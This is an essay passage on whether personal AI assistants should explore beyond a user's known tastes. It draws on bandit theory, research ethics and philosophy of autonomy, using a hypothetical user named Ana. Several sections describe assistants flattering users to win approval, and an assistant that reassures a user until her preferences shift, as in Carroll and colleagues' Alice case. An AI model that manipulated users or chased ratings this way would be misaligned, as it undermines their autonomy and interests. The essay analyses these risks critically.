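Frequent small changes are harder to follow than a few large ones. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) describes a worst case in which regret grows at least as fast as *T*^(2/3) under any policy. If the approval rates of two styles move by a total of 200 percentage points in ten years, the worst case would be a user whose favourite changes about every six months, with the new favourite leading by about 10 points each time. The assistant could not reliably tell which style was better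 before the favourite changed again.

*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) describes an algorithm whose regret depends only on how many times the best option changes. If Ana likes every briefing less during a bad winter but still likes style B best, that change doesn't add to the algorithm's regret.

These guarantees address the problem of an outdated picture of Ana's tastes. An exploration floor also preserves a little variety, though a 5% share for one of two styles gives an entropy of only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even mix. But all of these results assume that Ana's tastes would have changed in the same way whatever the assistant gave her, so they do not cover changes that the assistant causes.

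### When past choices shape later ones

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, drop that assumption. In their model, a system offers the user a menu of *k* items out of *n* in each round, and the user picks one. Ana's assistant might offer her two subjects each morning and write a briefing on the one she chooses. If *v* lists the share of each subject among all her past choices, her probability of choosing subject *i* from menu *K* is

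$$P(i) = \frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in K} f_j(v)}$$

where *f* is a score for how much she currently likes a subject. Because the scores depend on *v*, what she chose last year affects what she will choose today. The system receives a reward for each choice, and the rewards can change over time in ways it cannot predict.

A natural benchmark is the best fixed lottery over menus, such as offering economics and science every day. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can avoid linear regret against this benchmark, even if it knows exactly how the user's scores depend on her history.

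Their proof uses an example that also works for Ana. She likes economics more as its share of her past choices grows, and the same is true of science. She likes every other subject less as the share of economics grows. For almost seven of the ten years, the company earns money when she picks local news or economics. Offering those two subjects every day earns the most during that time, but it leaves her with no history of reading science when the payments change and only science earns money.

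If her lowest possible score is 0.01, she will now pick science over economics only about 2% of the time. If the assistant had offered both from the beginning, she would have picked science half the time. But that plan would have given up half of the early earnings, and gained nothing if the payments had never changed. The assistant must choose a plan before it can know which is better, and it can't undo that choice cheaply.

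Undoing it gets harder with time because every past choice counts equally. Suppose science makes up 10% of Ana's choices. After one year, she would have to read only science for about 46 mornings to raise its share to 20%. After ten years, it would take about 456 mornings.

### Why variety makes the problem solvable

Agarwal and Brown therefore use a more modest benchmark, the mixes of choices that the system can bring about immediately, whatever the user's history. These are varied mixes. Suppose Ana's score for any subject is always at least a fifth of the maximum. The goal is for her to read six subjects equally often, but her history has left science at the minimum score and the other five at the maximum. If the assistant offers science every day, paired with each of the others in turn, she will pick science one time in six (0.2/1.2) and divide her remaining choices equally among the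 other five.

In the same situation, the assistant could not make science half of her reading, because she would pick it only a sixth of the time even if it were on the menu every day. So a concentrated mix may be achievable only for users with the right history, but a sufficiently varied one is achievable for every user. If we compare the assistant only with varied mixes, an early mistake cannot prevent it from achieving the best of them.

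Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm whose regret against this benchmark is of order *T*^(3/4). It first keeps the user's choices close to evenly spread while it learns how her scores respond to small changes in her history. It then searches for the most rewarding mix among those that are varied enough and still achievable. Halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If Ana's average loss after one year were twice what she could accept, she would have to wait until year sixteen for it to become acceptable.

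The algorithm relies on two assumptions about the user. First, every subject must keep a minimum appeal to her. If the assistant offers two subjects out of 100, that minimum is 0.04 on a scale up to 1. Second, it must be possible to predict from her behaviour near an even mix of subjects how she would behave after any other history, including one she has never had. A person who acts normally until some threshold and then becomes obsessed with a subject would violate the second assumption.

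In the model, the company receives the reward. Agarwal and Brown give advertising revenue, watch time and purchases as examples, and they present variety as a way for a company to avoid driving users into "rabbit holes" that later stop producing reward. The model reflects Ana's satisfaction only through what she picks. A developer could define the reward as her enjoyment, but the theorem would not fully apply, because rewards in the model cannot depend on her past choices, and her enjoyment of a subject probably does.

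Still, this guarantee covers more of what people fear than the earlier ones do. The algorithm keeps the entropy of the user's choices, not just of the system's offers, above a minimum, so it directly limits how far the range of offers can shrink. It also limits how far her interests can narrow, if they depend on her history in the way the model assumes. Unlike Dean and Morgenstern's policy for holding preferences at their starting point, it doesn't treat every new interest as a loss.

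### If the user's history fades

People presumably care more about what they read last month than what they read nine years ago. A follow-up paper, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024), gives older choices less weight. If the user's memory covers roughly the last *T*^c rounds, for some *c* between 0 and 1, its algorithm achieves regret of order *T*^(1−c/4) against the same benchmark. This regret is *T*^(3/4) if old choices never fade, and it gets closer to linear as memory gets shorter, because the user's preferences then shift faster than the system can measure them.

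If her liking for a subject also stays roughly in proportion to its share of what she remembers, the system can achieve sublinear regret against almost any mix, including very concentrated ones. Agarwal and Brown point out that the system may be able to persuade the user to pick the most rewarding item in nearly every round. The regret rate is best when memory lasts about √*T* rounds, which is about 60 mornings over ten years of daily use.

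This weakens their earlier argument for variety. A company has reason to keep a user's choices varied if it might be unable to get her out of a rabbit hole. If her history fades within two months, the company can lead her into one and out again whenever the payments change. In this version of the model, the company can have low regret even when the user's choices have narrowed severely.

Without that link between liking and familiarity, the problem can be hard even for a system with a complete description of the user. Agarwal and Brown prove that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can come close to finding the best mix that the user's resulting preferences would sustain. If the user's memory covers only a fixed number of rounds, there are users for whom every algorithm has linear regret for a very long time, even when measured against varied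 mixes.

### Limiting what exploration costs the user

So far, the guarantees have concerned the long run, but Ana has to read the bad briefings in the meantime. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit this cost at every point in time. They imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind what the present version would have earned. If μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and μ(*a*ₛ) that of the option used in round *s*, the requirement is

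$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Suppose headlines are Ana's default and α = 0.1. Her expected number of good mornings must never drop below 54% of all mornings so far. Each morning of headlines adds 0.06 to the assistant's margin above this minimum. An untested style might never please her, so a single try could reduce the margin by 0.54. The assistant must therefore show headlines for nine mornings before each early try.

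The limit no longer restricts the assistant once there is enough evidence that the new style is good, but collecting that evidence can take a long time. With a simple version of the paper's statistical safeguard and a 5% allowance for error, the assistant would treat the first 45 tries of style B as worthless, even if B pleased her 80% of the time. At one try every ten mornings, those 45 tries would take 15 months. A safeguard designed for yes-or-no reactions would shorten this period to about ten weeks.

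Wu and colleagues prove that their method stays within the limit with high probability. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its extra regret is proportional to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss doubles the extra regret. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In practice the extra regret can be large, and *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) notes that such methods often stay with the default for a very long time. It proposes a less cautious test that returns to the default only when strictly necessary.

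Other papers apply the idea to more complex settings. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers situations that vary from round to round, such as weekdays and holidays. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers actions with later effects, where going back to the default may not immediately make up for earlier losses. For example, Ana might be too annoyed after a week of odd briefings to enjoy a normal one.

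A conservative limit caps the losses from exploration, but by itself it prevents none of the four kinds of narrowing. A developer could combine it with a floor, meaning a minimum share of exploratory briefings. If headlines please Ana 60% of the time, a 20% floor stays within the 10% limit in the long run as long as the exploratory briefings please her at least 30% of the time.

The limit applies to the total so far, so good mornings can offset bad ones. After two years of sending Ana headlines, the assistant could send her 81 useless briefings in a row without breaking the limit. For the same reason, the limit offers little protection against a single disastrous piece of advice.

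### Exploration by an assistant that acts

A bad briefing wastes a few minutes, but an assistant that can also send messages, delete files or move money may do something irreversible. Much of the theory of exploration rules this out by assuming a learner can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

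An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This demand is weak in one respect, because an agent that has destroyed everything of value still counts as optimal if it does as well as it can afterward. If the environment also does not offer near-perfect rewards forever, a theorem shows that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about.

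This is because such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 1,000 failures. In one possible environment, the 1,001st attempt would have led to perfect rewards forever. Since the agent has to be optimal in that environment too, it can never give up. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1%.

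Cohen and colleagues focus on the agent's own destruction, but the event could equally be the loss of Ana's savings or an unforgivable message to her sister. The theorem covers Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), even though Inq explores more when it expects to learn more.

An agent can reasonably stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 in each round or try an action that gives no reward until some unknown time, which may never come, and a reward of 1 from then on. At the start, one try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try in round 100, the chance of success is too small to justify another. An agent that stops there is sensible but not asymptotically optimal, because the action might have started giving rewards in round 101.

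The theorem counts against requiring an assistant to explore until it can be sure it has missed nothing. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants are doomed, because no developer needs a guarantee for every computable environment. A fixed minimum rate of exploration has a similar problem. If an assistant takes one exploratory action a day and one such action in 10,000 does irreversible harm, the chance of irreversible harm over ten years is about 31%. Ruling out certain actions, as the bandit algorithm FABLE does, avoids part of this risk, but somebody has to know in advance which ones to forbid.

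Cohen and colleagues' own solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor by letting the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. They prefer this to having a mentor veto dangerous actions, because a person who would never take a dangerous step in a complex situation might still fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it.

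If Ana is the mentor, the assistant will try only things she would try herself. This limit makes sense for her bank account, but it would do little to widen her interests. She needs much more protection from unfamiliar actions with her savings than from an article about glaciers.

### Reactions as the measure of success

None of these guarantees accounts for lost alternatives, because they measure only interactions between the user and the system. If Ana cancels her newspaper, for example, her assistant's calculated regret stays the same.

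The guarantees also mostly assume that her reactions measure what is good for her. Chen and colleagues describe the reward in bandit systems as a feedback signal such as a click. An assistant with low regret has therefore found what gets the best reactions, which may not be the best briefing or advice.

Suppose the two arms are flattering advice about Ana's sister, which Ana likes 80% of the time, and frank advice, which she likes 60% of the time. Such ratings are plausible, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred sycophantic answers. Lai and Robbins' theorem applies unchanged. An assistant that follows it perfectly would give Ana frank advice about 66 times in the first 1,000 answers and only about 12 times in the next 2,650. Under a conservative limit with flattery as the default, frank advice would count as a loss that the assistant must keep small.

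The theorems would also hold for a better signal, such as Ana's judgement of the advice a year later. But if she judged each year's advice as a whole, the assistant would have only ten reactions to learn from after a decade.

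## What respect for the user's autonomy asks

Ana could object that exploration fails to respect her autonomy, even if it made her briefings better. She asked for the news, and nobody asked her whether she wanted broader interests. Someone who favours exploration could also appeal to her autonomy, and reply that an assistant has more influence over her life if it only gives her what she already likes.

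AI ethics codes often demand respect for autonomy, but Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, complained that none defines it in a measurable way. Varshney notes that almost all theories of autonomy require liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity to act intentionally). Recommender systems threaten both, because they steer what people see and mostly let users only accept their terms or leave. Varshney suggests measuring the damage with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire that covers how well people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others control them. Averaging the results over many users would give the system a score.

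A questionnaire of this kind would be useful, but Ana might score well on it even if fifteen years of briefings had kept her as she was at 25, because she would be acting on her values and feeling no pressure. Philosophers have meant several things by autonomy, and in her case they lead to different conclusions. Comparing a greedy assistant with one that explores shows how. The exploring one sends the briefing it rates best on 19 mornings out of 20, but on the other it leads with a subject outside her profile, without asking or telling her.

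### What she wants, and what she wants to want

In the simplest sense, respecting Ana's autonomy means following her present wishes. This is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called freedom of action. Sider explains it in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as roughly the freedom to do what one wants. If Ana opens the app wanting economics and gets glaciers, the exploring assistant has failed her, and this will happen about 18 times a year.

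The greedy assistant doesn't always pass this test either, because its estimate of Ana's wishes may be out of date. Varshney quotes an argument by Cowls and co-authors that a system which never intervenes may not get the information it needs to serve the user properly later. So even someone who cares only about Ana's present wishes has a reason to want the assistant to explore. But if Ana already knows what she wants, the assistant can ask her.

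Frankfurt himself thought a free will required more than this. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he argued that people also have desires about their desires. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, the addict's will isn't free because it is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton.

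Gerald Dworkin developed a related view in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). For him, autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. If autonomy required only that the two levels of desire match, the addict could become autonomous just by no longer minding the addiction, an awkward result that Dworkin's view avoids.

Suppose Ana enjoys hearing that her sister is in the wrong, but wishes she were a fairer person. Her ratings record the enjoyment but not the wish. An assistant that learns only from ratings treats her as a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of her desires she acts on, whether or not it explores. Exploring gives no advantage here, because an article about glaciers has nothing to do with becoming fairer. Occasional surprises would help if she wanted to read widely, but the greedy assistant would serve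 her better if she wanted to become a serious economist. Neither assistant can find out which she wants without asking about her aims as well as her tastes.

### How she came to want it, and what else she could have had

The process that gives someone a desire can also lead them to approve of it on reflection. Two years of economics briefings, for example, may have made Ana proud of being an economics person. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) therefore looks at how a desire developed. Roughly, Ana is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that stops her reflecting, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

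Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes one way such a history can go wrong. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wants have shrunk to fit what it can get. Adaptation happens without the person noticing, unlike what he calls character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants. To tell adaptation from learning, Elster suggests looking at what happens when both options become available again. A preference formed by trying both should survive, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse.

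Suppose science drops out of Ana's briefing and she gradually stops caring about it. If it came back and her interest revived, her indifference would have been like the fox's indifference to the grapes. The greedy assistant never brings science back, so nobody, including Ana, finds out whether her interest would revive. The exploring assistant occasionally brings dropped subjects back. This seems to be the best argument from autonomy for unrequested exploration, because a user is unlikely to ask for something she has stopped wanting.

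The autonomy argument for exploration has limits. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that an adaptive preference can still be worth acting on if the person endorses it. Someone whose bad knee rules out mountains may come to love the local park, and there is nothing wrong with that. Christman's test also applies to preferences that the exploring assistant causes. Ana might become fascinated by glaciers because of exploratory articles that she took for ordinary news choices. Perhaps she wouldn't have minded had she known, but she can hardly consider the question if nobody tells her.

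Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), adds that an autonomous life needs an adequate range of options. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing important. Raz judges a range by its variety, not its number of options, so a choice among hundreds of identical houses counts for little. For the same reason, seventeen economics stories give Ana a narrower range than four stories on different subjects.

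How far the assistant should concern itself with Ana's range depends on what else she reads and hears. If she reads a newspaper and has talkative colleagues, she loses little from a narrow briefing. If she has cancelled the newspaper, her range shrinks with the briefing, and an assistant that explores restores some of it. However, Raz also makes independence a condition of autonomy, and manipulation violates it. His theory therefore gives a reason to widen what Ana sees, but also a reason not to do it in secret.

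### Experimenting on one person

Research ethics requires consent even when an experiment is harmless. The Belmont Report (1979), the founding American statement on research with human subjects, set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applied these to AI systems that automatically experiment on their users, where they mean protecting users' autonomy, minimising their risk and distributing that risk fairly. Fair distribution is easy for a personal assistant, because Ana, who puts up with the odd briefings, also gets any benefit. The difficulty is that she never agreed to them.

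A developer might deny that this is research. The Belmont Report defines research as an attempt to produce generalisable knowledge, whereas practice aims only to help the individual. An assistant that tries a second briefing style to learn about Ana resembles a doctor who switches a patient to another blood-pressure drug to see if it suits her better. The developer's reply is fair as long as the company does not also use Ana's reactions to train everyone's model. But the doctor would normally tell the patient about the switch.

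It also matters whether the assistant misleads the user. *The ethics of online research with unsuspecting users* (2017) separates ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page, from experiments in which a company alters its algorithm to mislead people. Leading with glaciers is closer to an A/B test. Telling Ana that she should take the job, when the assistant rates that advice as worse, would be closer to deception. People seem to care especially about openness. In Straub's research, described in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, nearly 40% of users valued transparency most in social-media experiments, more than chose the research purpose or the effects of the intervention.

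Some writers think people are often inconsistent in demanding consent. Meyer (2015) argues that it can be more ethical to test A against B without consent than to follow a hunch and impose A on everyone. When A is imposed, nobody consents to it either, and nobody learns whether it works. Meyer calls the failure to see this the A/B illusion. For example, the publisher Pearson Education drew criticism for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software. In the test, students who got no messages attempted more problems, so adding the messages for everyone would have made things worse.

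*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this reaction, with 5,873 people. In the first, participants rated a hospital director's plan to prevent infections from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for printing safety precautions on doctors' badges, 4.35 for putting up posters, and 2.74 for assigning patients at random to one or the other. The researchers classified participants' comments in four of the experiments. Among people who read about a test, 18% complained that the patients had not consented or been notified, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read that the director or doctor simply imposed a policy.

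Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%. A random choice between the two is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. In seven of the nine scenarios, Dietvorst and colleagues compared the experiment with each person's less-liked policy, which they had to estimate because each participant had rated only one option. The difference vanished (3.48 for the experiment, 3.44 for the worse policy).

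Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than the policy each person liked less. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, though 37% ranked the experiment best of the three. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reports seven replications with 5,200 people that did not find enough evidence of a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that long descriptions may have tired the participants and made their answers uninformative.

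Some people probably object to experiments as such, others prefer them, and the share in each group depends on how researchers describe the choice. These people were judging hospitals and employers from outside the experiment, so we can't infer from their answers what Ana would accept.

Meyer's argument about consistency doesn't depend on the surveys, and part of it applies to Ana. She never chose style A; the greedy assistant settled on it after one lucky morning, so every later briefing is rather like an untested policy. But the argument assumes that nobody chose the existing option and that neither option is known to be better. The first assumption fails if Ana asked for economics, and the second becomes doubtful as evidence builds up. After one good morning for headlines and one bad one for the longer style, the assistant still knows little about either, so trying the longer style again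 imposes very little on her. If a hundred trials of each have shown that she dislikes the longer style, another trial needs a different justification, such as a real possibility that her tastes have changed. Meyer's argument therefore supports exploration where there is doubt, but gives much weaker support to exploration at a fixed rate forever.

### Mill's experiments of living

John Stuart Mill seems an obvious ally for anyone who wants assistants to explore. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, it is useful for them to hold different opinions until they get much better at seeing all sides of a question. He also thinks argument alone can't settle which ways of life are worth living, so there should be "different experiments of living", and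 people should be free to try them as long as they do not injure others.

Mill's second argument is that choosing exercises a person's judgement and self-control, which grow with use, like muscles. Someone who lets the world pick their plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, even if the plan is a good one.

Both arguments count against a life in which Ana takes whatever the greedy assistant sends. But Mill wanted people to test ways of life "when any one thinks fit to try them", and the exploring assistant decides for Ana when to try something new. This hardly matters for the argument from fallibility, because Ana can learn that glaciers interest her no matter who picked the article. It matters more for the argument from choice, because she practises judging the article but not deciding to look beyond her usual subjects.

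Elsewhere in the book, Mill is more tolerant of interference than this suggests. He borrows from Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop. A greedy assistant can reduce that variety while leaving the user's freedom intact. In the fourth chapter, Mill allows others to offer a person considerations and exhortations, and even to press them on the person uninvited, as long as the person remains the final judge. This would permit an assistant to show Ana an unwelcome article openly, but it doesn't support experiments that someone else chooses and disguises.

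Mill's experiments are useful to society because different people try different things. But if a few companies supplied the exploratory articles, a million users like Ana might all be introduced to glaciers, and society would have no more experiments to compare than before.

### January and June

Ana might settle the matter by giving permission. In January she tells the assistant to send her one article a week that argues against her views, and to keep doing so even if she complains. In June she tells it to stop. Which instruction should it follow?

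Carroll and colleagues begin with a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The researchers compare eight standards for judging what an AI should do when a person's preferences change. The table applies these to Ana, assuming that she would have kept her January view if she had never received the articles, and that her objection lasts for the rest of the year.

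| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Result in June |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | January Ana's, for the whole year | The articles continue |
| Real-time reward | Each week's Ana, for that week | They stop |
| Final reward | December Ana's, for the whole year | They stop, and starting was a mistake |
| Myopic reward | This week's Ana, with no thought for later weeks | They stop |
| Natural shifts | The Ana who would have existed without the assistant | They continue |
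| Constrained real-time | Each week's Ana, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | They should never have started |
| Privileged reward | One Ana whom somebody has declared correct | Depends on which |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Ana | Either answer may pass |

Under real-time or final reward, an assistant can score higher by making the user easier to please, even though both look like plain respect for the user. In the second half of Alice's story, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her earlier self. Ana's assistant could likewise spend the spring telling her that her views are already well balanced, until she sees no point in the articles.

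The natural-shifts standard avoids favouring a version of Ana that the assistant has created. Oddly, though, it also leaves out the one thing she has learned about the articles. She found out that they were shrill and repetitive by reading them, and she would never have read them without the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard called ParetoUD. A policy passes if every version of the person thinks it at least as good as having no assistant, and if no other policy that meets this first condition would be better for one version without being worse for another. They warn that the standard may permit only inaction. If the assistant is useful in other ways, the standard can have the opposite problem and permit more than one policy. Suppose that both Anas value the ordinary briefings at 3 points a week, and that adding a challenging article is worth 2 more points to January's Ana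 but 1 less to June's. The week is then worth 5 to January's Ana and 2 to June's with the article, and 3 to each without it. Both policies are better than having no assistant, and each is the best one for one of the two Anas, so the standard can't choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also acknowledge that their framework has no explicit way to express preferences about being influenced, such as the one Ana expressed in January. In the framework, her request looks the same as an ordinary fondness for contrary articles, although Frankfurt would call the fondness a desire and the request a desire about her desires.

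Dworkin's favourite example fits her request better. Odysseus orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later commands, so that he can get past the Sirens alive. Ignoring those commands limits his liberty but, for Dworkin, respects his autonomy. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts, which authorise treatment in a future crisis even if the patient refuses it at the time.

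The case for treating Ana this way in June is much weaker. Odysseus knew that the song would distort his judgement, that the effect would pass, and that giving in would kill him. Psychiatric contracts usually take effect only when the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Ana is in her right mind, may go on objecting for years, and risks little by reading fewer articles. By June she has also read about twenty of them, whereas in January she was guessing. Mill was suspicious of permanent self-binding for a related reason. Discussing people who sell themselves into slavery, he writes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

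Still, Ana may have foreseen this complaint in January. If she wrote then, "I'll want to stop because I hate being contradicted", she was doing what Elster calls character planning, and an assistant that dropped the articles at her first complaint would deny her a say in her own character. In June, it could remind her of what she wrote and ask whether she has changed her mind or is just annoyed. That would respect her earlier request while leaving the decision to her.

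If Ana still says stop, the different senses of autonomy lead to different conclusions. Respecting her present wishes means stopping the articles. So does the rule against experiments without consent, because the Belmont Report lets people withdraw at any time, so her January permission covers only the articles sent before June. Raz's concern that people have an adequate range of options leans towards continuing, at least if Ana has few other sources, but his condition of independence makes it hard to justify forcing the articles on her.

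For Frankfurt and Dworkin, the answer depends on what she now thinks on reflection. If she still wants to be someone who hears the other side and merely finds it unpleasant this week, the assistant has more reason to follow her January request. If she has decided that these articles are a poor way to become that person, it has more reason to follow her June objection. Christman and Elster would also want to know how the objection came about. There would be good reason to accept it if she had read twenty bad articles, and reason to doubt it if it followed five months of reassurance from the assistant. The January request needs the same scrutiny, since she may have made it after the assistant persuaded her that she was closed-minded. To settle this, someone would have to check what the assistant told her over those months, and she may not remember much of it.

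## The case for an exploration requirement, premise by premise

When Ana asked in January for a weekly article against her views, she chose exploration for herself. An exploration requirement would also apply to people who never asked for it, so it needs a further argument:

1. An assistant that learns from one person's reactions and does not explore will narrow.
2. That narrowing is bad for the person, by standards the person could accept.
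3. Exploration prevents or reduces it at a tolerable cost.
4. Developers and users will not supply enough exploration unless someone makes them.
5. So a developer, a standard or a law should require it.

Each premise is easier to defend for some kinds of narrowing than for others, and the argument works only if all four hold for the same kind.

### Whether the assistant will narrow

The first premise is false if taken literally. A greedy assistant settles on the better briefing style for most users like Ana. If she tires of subjects quickly, it may rotate them without being told to explore, and if her circumstances vary enough, her reactions can correct its mistakes. She can also break any pattern by typing a request.

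A weaker premise is much harder to reject, namely that without exploration some assistants will get stuck and their logs won't show which ones. In the example with two briefing styles, more than 15% of users ended up with the worse one permanently. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, answers were about a third less varied when a memory system selected or summarised the user's history. A risk of that size can justify a rule even if most assistants would never get stuck, just as laws can require smoke alarms even though most houses will never catch fire.

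The weaker premise covers only the assistant's picture of Ana and the range of what it offers her. Nobody has shown that assistants with memory narrow their users' interests or beliefs over months. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) noted in April that no study had directly tested even how personalisation affects the news and sources a chatbot presents.

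### Whether Ana would call it bad

The easiest case is an assistant stuck with a wrong picture of its user. If Ana would be happier with the longer briefing but keeps getting headlines, the assistant is failing by the standard it already uses, which is her reaction.

It is harder to condemn an assistant for offering Ana a shrinking range of things, because she may want a specialist or may hear about everything else on the radio. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who work in academic publishing, warned in The Scholarly Kitchen that an AI may become more convenient as it adapts to someone, while the range of its thinking shrinks unnoticed. One of their readers objected that science has always needed people with strong prior beliefs, and that bias can be useful to society as long as it is personal. Even if that is true, Ana's own bias could leave her worse off. The benefit to society also depends on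 people having different biases, which may become more alike if assistants from a few companies help to form them.

Much depends on what "could accept" means. With enough persuasion, Ana could accept almost any standard, including one her assistant had taught her. But if only her present standards count, a person whose interests have already narrowed will see nothing wrong. A middle option is to tell her what changed and ask whether she minds. The assistant might say, "Science last led your briefing in March. I dropped it after you skipped two items." If she doesn't mind, the narrower briefing is her own business. If she is surprised and wants science back, she has a complaint by her own standards.

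She would probably not discover the omission by herself. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) observes that a search engine prompts people to scan several sources, while ChatGPT gives a single coherent answer that discourages comparison.

Asking the user works when the assistant's picture of her is stuck or its range of offers is shrinking, and in many cases where she has lost alternatives. It works less well if the assistant has changed her, or has kept her as she was at 25, because the assistant's influence then partly shapes her answer. The second premise is therefore weakest when the assistant has narrowed the user herself, which is the kind of narrowing people fear most.

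### Whether exploration helps enough

The best case for the third premise is the ten-year example in which headlines begin to please Ana more after three years. With a 5% floor, she has 37 fewer good mornings if her tastes never change and 196 more if they do, so the floor is worth having if the chance of such a change is above about 16%. Most people would probably say their own tastes are more likely than that to shift within a decade.

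However, this argument addresses an assistant whose picture of the user has stopped changing. If exposure builds her interest in a subject, a minimum rate of exploration only slows that growth, and exploration may even find the subject that absorbs her most. Requiring at least 5% of answers to be impartial lowered her risk of false certainty only from 50% to 49%. If the assistant can move her money, one exploratory action could harm her more than all her bad briefings combined.

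A developer could also follow the rule without achieving anything. Staiman and Zhou warn that a standing instruction such as "challenge my assumptions" can turn into "a ritual phrase that produces a ritual paragraph of mild caveats". An assistant could add a paragraph like that to one answer in twenty, and Ana would soon learn to skip it.

A defender can reply that the kind of exploration should fit the problem. The assistant could try other briefing styles and subjects, ask Ana about notes that may be out of date, search for evidence against her view when she has to decide about a job, and never experiment with her savings. This makes the third premise much more plausible, but it also changes the conclusion, because a rule that only set a percentage would not ensure any of these behaviors.

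### Who would supply it

Developers have a clear reason to build assistants that explore too little. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to come back for them, which the researchers call a "perverse incentive". Exploration also lowers approval at first, and its benefits come later. With a 5% floor, correcting an unlucky start takes about 80 mornings even if all goes well, so a company that tested the floor for a month would mostly see the drop in approval. Advertising may add to the pressure, because it rewards frequent use. According to Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

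Companies have also resisted the milder duty to offer users recommendations that don't rely on profiling. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked a European court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from several duties, including this one.

But companies also have reasons to explore. Google's researchers linked exploration to a better long-term experience for users, and a company that expects to keep Ana as a user for ten years should care how well its assistant serves her in the eighth. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described working with psychologists and tracking users' well-being over time, though the company had not published the data.

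These examples are only partial evidence, because users in 2025 could see the flattery and complained about it. Ana can't complain about a subject she has forgotten or a briefing style she has seen once, so the kind of complaints that led to GPT-4o's correction would not accumulate.

The user could ask for more variety herself, but few people adjust such settings. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* quotes Altman as saying, "Almost no one wants to go set sliders". If Altman is right, nearly everyone will get the developer's default.

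### Should an assistant reflect its user?

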